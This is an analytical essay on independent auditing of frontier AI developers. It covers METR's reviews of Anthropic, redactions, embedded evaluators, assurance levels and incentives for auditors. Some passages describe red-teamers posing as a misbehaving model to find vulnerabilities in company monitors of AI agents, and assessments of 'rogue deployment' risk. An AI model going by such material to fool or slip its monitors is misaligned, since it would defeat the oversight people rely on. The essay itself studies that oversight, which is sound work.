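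The process also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier problems. The public therefore read a better argument than the one Anthropic first made, but METR disclosed these numbers, so readers at least know that the argument needed work.

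METR acknowledged that its practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence, including written or spoken answers from staff that METR presumably had to take largely on trust. The 2025 review is good evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument but weaker evidence that the facts behind it were complete.

The next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR wrote separate reviews of the February 11 version and the one it received on March 3. Publishing both was a good solution because readers can see what METR thought of the argument before Anthropic revised it. METR had also received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

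METR did the same in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in some field. This time METR recommended that readers use its review of the original text, which found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff on how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

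METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one person's missing answer to a question as a "no". This was probably an honest mistake, and it did not decide the verdict. But one answer matters more in a small sample, and an outsider who saw only the summary would have had little chance of noticing the error.

METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, which included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A company applying a safety framework has to decide whether to release a model before it has several months of such reassuring experience.

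The May review was also more limited than the 2025 review in one respect, because METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave material out of its risk report. In 2025 Anthropic had asked METR to judge whether its redactions were fair. The report reviewed in May relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, but it left that material out without marking any redactions.

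Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published its review of that part of the report on October 20. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason is less reassuring than it sounds because models keep getting more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

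Inside access made this verdict harsher. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its power to veto the review. However, outsiders may never hear about a review that a company vetoes, and the publication of one critical review does not show whether Anthropic would have allowed a more critical one.

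### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

By the time that review appeared, Anthropic had announced a different arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), the company said it had started to give a team from METR access to its internal systems close to that of an employee. An independent evaluator with this level of access is called an *embedded evaluator*.

Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a broader plan to let evaluators from several organizations use processes, systems and data comparable to those available to the company's own risk assessment teams. In the earlier reviews, METR worked mostly from documents that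 Anthropic handed over and from conversations with staff, whereas evaluators with access to the systems can come across things that nobody thought to hand over.

METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments, and Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic kept a *redaction right*, a contractual right to remove material from an evaluator's published report. According to EconoTimes, it covers certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said it cannot make everything public itself because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The commercial reason deserves particular attention because evaluators often need information about training and computing power to explain how fast a company is progressing.

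The strongest argument for embedding evaluators is how limited outside testing used to be. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo argues that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, while a company is using an unreleased model internally. Its example is the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which arose well before the final version. Many risks also depend on things that testing the model alone cannot reveal, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all uses of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo evaluates models and is moving toward embedded work, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't determine whether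 its argument is sound.

Anthropic has also engaged other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, among others. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them. The October terms are therefore Anthropic's own, and nothing in the announcement suggests that other companies have to offer the same.

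Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. A broad redaction right makes tests hard to repeat, because a reader can't rerun a test on data that the company has removed.

### What Anthropic cut in November

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much a company can remove when it has the right to redact. The evaluators tried to determine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on better AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to check each model before the next one arrives.

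METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, so most of the work took place before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and got more access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive hands-on access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

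Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team guessed, also with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

Most of the public evidence comes from a composite index of many capability tests. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and that METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers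 gave 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration and 2.9 would mean a dramatic one, so the test scores alone cannot show that "about two" is right. METR also relied on evidence from inside Anthropic, most of which readers can't see.

METR wrote at the top of its assessment that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

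METR could disclose all this because it had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right in the statement at the top, in notes in the text where a cut mattered, and in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had not had this right, readers might reasonably have assumed that its conclusion came from the published test scores.

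METR's descriptions of what readers could not see have varied a good deal between its publications:

| METR publication | What METR told readers about missing material |
|---|---|
| Review of the pilot report, October 2025 | Anthropic had made small cuts to its own report, and the reasons for them were justified on balance |
| Review on automated research, May 2026 | The report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence |
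| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | Except where noted, no other redacted information was important to the conclusions |
| Review on automated research, November 5, 2026 | The text describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |
| Assessment of research speed, November 5, 2026 | Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence |

In the first case, Anthropic cut material from its own report and asked METR to comment on the cuts. In November, Anthropic cut material from METR's report. METR could still tell readers that the cuts mattered, but it did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for them. METR wrote that the cuts left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

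Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, as Brinsa recounts. This is a serious argument. If the main worry is that AI development is moving too quickly, publishing those details could add to the problem. But a company could make the same argument about almost any fact about how it builds models, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic applied it narrowly.

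Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had argued the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She works at METR but was giving her own views. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions, because a reader who sees the evidence can form an independent view. Publishing the evidence also lets companies copy one another's safety practices, brings in scientists who don't profit from speed, and makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly. She thought METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, since a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment falls well short of it.

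The two positions overlap. Cotra expects some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property, and McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. They differ on how much the public should have to take on trust, and the October terms give Anthropic considerable discretion over that.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest example of what inside access can add is one phrase in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR had, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

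METR also calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was therefore accurate in a narrow sense, but a reader could easily imagine a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because of a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The threshold is presumably at or near a doubling, since that is the figure Anthropic said it had not reached.

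Anthropic can fairly answer that its public wording matched its central estimate, and that it believed the true figure was probably lower still. But it left out the chance that it was wrong, which was the most useful thing for an outsider to know, because a warning threshold is supposed to make a company more careful before it is certain of the danger. A scorer working from public documents could not have found the omission, and would probably have given Anthropic credit for disclosure because the public version contained a clear statement.

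The discrepancy became public about 12 weeks after the risk report came out. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, but it evidently left this part in even though it was mildly embarrassing. Readers would not have learned of the private wording if METR had not seen it or if Anthropic had redacted it.

### What other developers allow

Most of METR's published reviews are of Anthropic, but other companies have given METR access for particular projects. In late 2025 METR set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results to describe the industry. It first tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in May as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

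METR assessed whether AI agents that the companies were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", which roughly means running without the company's permission or control. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Unlike in the reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR chose the question itself and put it to all four companies. A company that writes its own risk report can give most space to the dangers it handles well, and asking every company the same question makes that harder.

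Access varied, and the most unusual case was again at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehavior. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and found several new vulnerabilities. METR still concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, because monitors that also had access to the researcher's notes and planning would have detected the attempt almost immediately.

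OpenAI later allowed a similar exercise, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks stress-testing the company's internal monitoring. METR reported in October 2026 that they had also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had previously let METR evaluate models before their release, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. This access was substantial, but each project was temporary. METR's list of its work includes nothing at OpenAI like the six-person team at Anthropic.

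Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, and METR says they have also provided access and free use of their models. Amazon did not take part in the Frontier Risk Report. xAI and Nvidia are not listed among METR's partners, although both have agreed under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. They may be using other evaluators. A company that lets no evaluators in avoids the kind of criticism that Anthropic received in May and October, so comparing companies by the number of problems evaluators have reported would penalize the more open ones.

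### Checking an argument and checking a promise

In most of its work with Anthropic, METR has assessed whether the company's models were dangerous and whether its reasoning about the danger was sound. A compliance review would instead check whether Anthropic did what its safety framework required. If a company skipped a test it had promised to run before release, but the model turned out to be harmless, a risk evaluator could correctly report that the danger was low even though the company had broken its promise. A company could also follow a weak framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

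METR's May review shows how much an evaluator's verdict can depend on the question asked. Anthropic would have passed if the evaluator had asked only whether the risk was very low. But the same review would count against the company if it had promised to demonstrate the very low risk with adequate evidence before releasing the model.

The two tasks do overlap. In 2025 METR saw the evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold, and a compliance reviewer would request the same evidence. The November finding about the early warning threshold comes closest to a check on a promise, because METR compared Anthropic's models with a threshold that Anthropic had set. But METR said only that it was plausible the models had crossed it. A verdict on compliance would require settling whether they had, establishing what Anthropic had promised to do in that case, and examining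 what it did.

Cotra doubts that outsiders should concentrate on verification yet. She thinks companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather evaluators form hypotheses about the danger and look for evidence, as scientists do. She is probably right about claims such as "the risk is low", but many promises are narrower. Evaluators can check a company's records to see whether it tested a model before release, or limited access to its weights to the people who needed it, without waiting for a better science of AI risk.

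Embedded evaluators are much better placed to answer such questions than reviewers who work from a risk report. When Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture, it said embedded evaluators could follow its decisions about building and deploying models, speak directly to employees and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". The October announcement commits METR to publishing risk assessments, but it does not mention publishing findings on whether Anthropic has kept each commitment.

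## What makes an outside audit trustworthy?

Anthropic chose METR, agreed the terms of its access and kept the right to remove material from its reports. METR's findings may still be right, but readers who can't see the evidence have to judge them partly by these arrangements. Accounting and pollution control have relied on outside auditors for decades and have had the same problem. The best experiment on reducing it took place at factories in western India.

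### Six decisions that shape an audit

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor. An auditor who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one auditor's questions can look for another. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this, because a company gains less by switching if every auditor insists on the same access. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

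Trust also depends on who pays the auditor. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy, because in December 2025 the two set up a business group to sell services built on Claude. Apollo Research also charges market rates, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and requires staff with a financial interest to step aside. These rules remove the most obvious incentive to favor the client, but not the hope of another contract, which is probably a stronger incentive.

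Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees must be a small part of its income, but the unit that does the evaluating could depend heavily on them.

The third decision is what standard to apply. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to do well on them. An auditor asked to certify that a model is "safe" in this sense would have no firm standard to judge it against. A company's own safety framework, even if weak, gives the auditor a written one.

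Auditors need to know what they can inspect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, recommends starting with three areas: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Brundage and colleagues would add training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It also matters who selects the files, because an auditor who sees twenty launch records picked by the company learns much less than one who picks five at random.

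Anthropic's rights over the publication of outside reviews have already changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but made no cuts, and that METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Under the approach METR published on October 14, a company that removes an embarrassing fact has to accept a public note that it removed something important.

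The last decision is what to do after a bad finding. Under the accord, a committee of the company's board decides this. GovAI recommends clear ways to escalate findings, along with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Without an agreed way to escalate, an evaluator who discovers a serious problem the day before a launch may have to choose between raising it privately with management and breaching their contract.

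### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) deals with the lack of a standard by using the company's own safety framework as the standard. A separate *adequacy review* would assess whether that framework is good enough.

This narrowness helps because two people who disagree completely about the risks of AI can still agree on whether a test took place before a launch. The drawback is that a company with a framework as loosely worded as xAI's could hardly fail the audit.

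Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to give assurance to people inside and outside the company, including the board. But reviews require money and staff time, and showing a reviewer a company's security arrangements makes a leak more likely. The paper also lists damage to a company's reputation as a drawback. That is fair if the reviewer makes a mistake or if only the more open companies submit to reviews, but a review that could never damage a company's reputation would be of little use to anyone outside it.

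The paper divides the design of a review into six questions and suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive answers to each. The range of possible reviews is very wide, as these examples illustrate:

| Question | A light review might have | A thorough review might have |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | One firm that the company hires | A team with experience of both auditing and AI safety |
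| What sources does the reviewer use? | Documents that the company selects | Documents that the reviewer selects, system logs and private interviews |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | One overall verdict | A verdict on each promise and the seriousness of each breach |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The verdicts, the reasons and the importance of any redactions |
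| How do findings affect decisions? | Management receives a report | The board has to respond before the next major release |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Every year and before major releases |

A company could truthfully announce either kind as a "third-party compliance review." Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had both committed to commissioning reviews when the paper appeared in May 2025. The value of those commitments depends on the details in the right-hand columns.

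### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose to partly address this problem by labeling each audit with the amount of confidence it can support. They also propose broader audits than Homewood and colleagues do. Auditors would verify a company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, regulations, and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, and they would examine the company as a whole as well as its models.

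The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines particular systems | The claims about those systems hold up if the company's information is accurate and complete | The best of existing practice; recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
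| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's main claims probably hold up, though it could still have deceived the auditor | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers systems and internal processes more fully | Serious deception is less likely than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
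| AAL-4 | Works in a way that can detect any major deception by the company | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything that matters to the result | Not yet feasible |

The top level is hard to reach because an auditor would need to know that the company had not left out anything important, such as a second set of test results or a model running on computers it never mentioned. The paper calls for philanthropists, governments and companies to fund research on how to verify this.

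People could easily misread the labels, because a level describes how far to trust an audit's findings, and those findings may be terrible. If companies start to advertise "AAL-2 audits", readers will still need to ask what the auditor found. The paper also recommends that auditors state the assumptions each finding depends on, and that a finding lapse when its assumptions stop being true. This seems essential because a company may release several models in the months after an audit.

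The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and other groups that could expect work or influence if its proposals succeed. They know the subject better than almost anyone, and they also have an interest in the conclusion that companies need more auditing. (The paper warns that a contributor does not necessarily endorse every claim in it.)

### An example: OpenAI's promise about biological weapons

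Take OpenAI's promise to hold back a model at the "High" level of biological capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An auditor checking this promise for one model would need the following records:

- the version of the framework in force on the day of the decision, and any internal guidance on what "sufficiently" means;
- all results from the biological tests, including abandoned runs, with notes on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities;
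- the design of the safeguards, the tests of them, and a list of the attacks that got through;
- the papers and minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises OpenAI's leadership on these decisions, and the leadership's final decision;
- system logs showing who could use the model on which dates, and which safeguards were running;
- reports of safeguard failures after the launch, and any complaints from staff.

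Documents tend to record what people decided and leave out what they were worried about, so the auditor would also interview:

- the testers, about whether they had enough time and whether anyone asked them to drop or repeat a test;
- the engineers who built the safeguards, about the weaknesses they knew of at launch;
- members of the advisory group, especially any who disagreed with its recommendation, and the executive who made the decision;
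- people who had raised concerns or left the team, without their managers present.

Suppose the records show that the model reached the High level in March, the advisory group judged the safeguards sufficient on May 3, and the model launched on May 10. A compliance reviewer would probably find that OpenAI had kept its promise. The reviewer would have good grounds to find a breach if the group had not met until May 12, or if the company had switched off some safeguards for certain customers without anyone assessing the effect.

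The case is harder if the group met on time, looked at thin evidence and sincerely decided that it was enough. This may well be compliance, because OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. An adequacy reviewer, or an auditor applying best practice, could still call the decision bad. An honest auditor would report the two verdicts separately, because a headline such as "OpenAI passes safety audit" would hide the second.

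The assurance level would determine how much a reader could rely on the first verdict. At AAL-1, a reader could conclude that the records OpenAI supplied were consistent with its promise. An AAL-2 auditor would have wider access and depend less on OpenAI's word, and so could say with more confidence that OpenAI had kept its promise. Neither level could rule out that OpenAI had hidden more alarming test results.

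### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

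The new system assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, while true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

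Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from finding more honest firms. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

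The Gujarat result is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and AI companies now choose and often pay their evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants did. But at least four differences limit how well the result applies to AI audits.

The experiment tested several changes together, so it doesn't show whether paying auditors from a central fund would have worked without the repeat measurements, or whether the repeat measurements would have worked without the fund. An AI company that paid its audit fees into a pool but still chose the auditor would be copying only part of what was tested.

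Repeat measurements also work best when there is a right answer. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, but there is no equivalent test for the claim that a model is unlikely to have dangerous goals. Some of what AI auditors check can be rechecked, however. A second team could rerun a sample of tests, compare dates in the logs or see whether people on an access list still need access. Random rechecks of these kinds of promises seem feasible and cheap, and it is a little surprising that they get so little attention in the debate about AI auditing.

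Assigning auditors at random requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Only a handful of groups can currently assess a frontier model, and each has to earn a company's trust on security before it sees anything important. If only three groups were eligible, the company would still know roughly which auditor to expect.

Finally, Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Truthful reports put the worst polluters at risk of closure, which is probably why they cut their pollution. Equally truthful reports on voluntary promises may change behavior much less, because nobody has to act on them.

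Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, but I know of no reason to think METR or Apollo Research has done so.

The usual worry about AI evaluators is that friendship, gratitude or the wish to be invited back affects which questions they ask and how they interpret ambiguous evidence.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators such as METR, citing the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no.

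Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The financial ties are less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but Gyges estimates that its free use of their models is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR received $10 million from a program that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Gyges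 suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

METR is also small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end its access. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That rule is stricter than many nonprofits would adopt, but it doesn't cover investors, the main subject of Gyges's complaint about funding. METR lists a wide range of other donors, and its *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, so its future shouldn't depend on any single $10 million grant.

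METR's publications since the essay appeared also count in its favor. In October it criticized Anthropic's risk report more sharply than an evaluator beholden to the company probably would have. The October terms on redaction help too. But neither answers what seems to be Gyges's strongest point, that Anthropic can revoke access. METR can tell the public what it found, but it can't make Anthropic keep giving it access afterwards.

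METR made a similar point about itself in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Its role has grown a great deal since then, but it was Amodei who made the comparison with bank supervision.

Better rules on conflicts of interest would settle part of the dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it. AEF-1 covers jobs that anyone on the evaluation holds at the company or a direct competitor at the same time, but not recent jobs, past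 consulting or pending job offers. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the standard required. Still, most readers would consider a possible job at Anthropic more important than many of the things AEF-1 does cover. A better rule would remove anyone in such talks from the assessment.

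### Who could hire the auditors instead?

Letting companies hire their own evaluators is the quickest arrangement and the only one in wide use, but it also lets the company set the limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose well but is giving the assessors less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged in September. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the assessment for that reason alone.

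Pooled funding would come closer to the Gujarat system. Companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and an independent body could choose each company's auditor. The companies would lose the power to reward a lenient auditor with more work. They might keep considerable influence if they controlled the body's board, and a company could leave a voluntary pool after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after scandals such as Enron, to inspect the auditors of American public companies.

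Philanthropic money is another form of pooled funding, and METR already receives some. It lets an evaluator work without fees from the companies it evaluates, but the donors may have interests of their own, as the argument over Coefficient Giving shows.

Government institutes don't depend on fees or donors. They can also work with classified information about weapons, which private evaluators usually can't see. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The companies gave them access voluntarily, so a public institute without legal powers can lose access, as METR can. An institute's priorities can also change with the government. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on national security and American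 competitiveness. A government also has conflicts of interest if it buys AI systems or wants domestic companies to outcompete foreign ones.

Changing who employs auditors would not create more experts. METR partners with Britain's AI Security Institute, which also helps fund it, and has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Public bodies are therefore already drawing on the same small group of people as the companies. METR advertises salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, which many governments would find hard to match. Brundage and colleagues list expanding auditing quickly without lowering its quality among the most urgent challenges.

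Strict independence rules make the shortage of qualified auditors worse in the short run. The people who best understand how a frontier developer works have often worked at one. A four-year cooling-off period would exclude many of them, and knowledge in this field goes out of date within months. A shorter period, with recusal from audits of a former employer, would probably be a better compromise.

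Dividing the work would also help. An ordinary audit firm can determine whether a committee met before a launch or whether former employees still have access to model weights, and it has decades of practice at finding missing records. The few people who can judge the quality of a dangerous-capability test could spend their time on that, and a second group could recheck a random sample of both kinds of work.

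## When does reputation make a company keep its word?

Better auditing makes people more likely to find out when a company breaks a promise. Whether the company then behaves differently also depends on how those people respond and how much their response hurts the company.

A simple model combines these things. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will keep a costly promise if:

*cost of keeping it < chance of detection × chance that its audiences react × loss if they do*

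Detection here means that customers, governments and other audiences learn of the breach. An auditor who reports only to the company's board may not make this more likely, which is a good reason to want what Wang and colleagues call mechanisms for public verification.

A company that has promised to hold back a model until it has better safeguards might lose $200 million by waiting. If it launches anyway, there is a 30% chance that its audiences find out and, if they do, a 50% chance that they react strongly enough to cost it $1 billion. The expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $150 million. That is less than the cost of waiting, so the company launches. If auditors double the chance of detection to 60%, the expected loss rises to $300 million and the company waits.

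Any chance of detection above 40% would have been enough, so monitoring can work even if it misses more than half of all breaches. At the original 30% chance of detection, the company would also wait if the chance of a reaction rose above 67%, or if the loss rose above about $1.33 billion. But the three factors multiply, so one very low factor can keep the expected loss small even when the others are high. If audiences react to only one breach in ten, the expected loss is just $100 million even when detection is certain.

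A company can also decline to make the promise. Suppose that promising brings in $180 million of goodwill, for instance from customers who prefer a careful supplier. The company's options are then worth:

| What the company does | At 30% detection | At 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise | $0 | $0 |
| Promises and keeps its word | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Promises and breaks its word | +$30 million | −$120 million |

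Monitoring works best on promises that somebody rewards. With weak monitoring, this company makes a promise and breaks it. Strong monitoring leads it to make no promise, which is more honest but doesn't make the model any safer. If the goodwill were worth $250 million, more than the cost of waiting, the same improvement in monitoring would lead the company to make the promise and keep it.

### Future profits as a bond

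*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains what a firm loses by breaking its word. It considers a firm that promises high quality to customers who can't judge the product before they buy it, when no court will enforce the promise. The firm can make the product cheaply and still sell it at the high price, but by the next period every customer knows, and none ever trusts the firm again. The firm therefore has to weigh one period of unusually high profit against all the future profit it would have earned by staying honest, which acts like a bond that it forfeits if it cheats.

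Their less obvious result is that a firm may cheat even when all its customers would find out. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, a firm earns nothing extra by being honest, so it has nothing to lose and always cheats. Honesty is worthwhile only if customers pay a premium for it.

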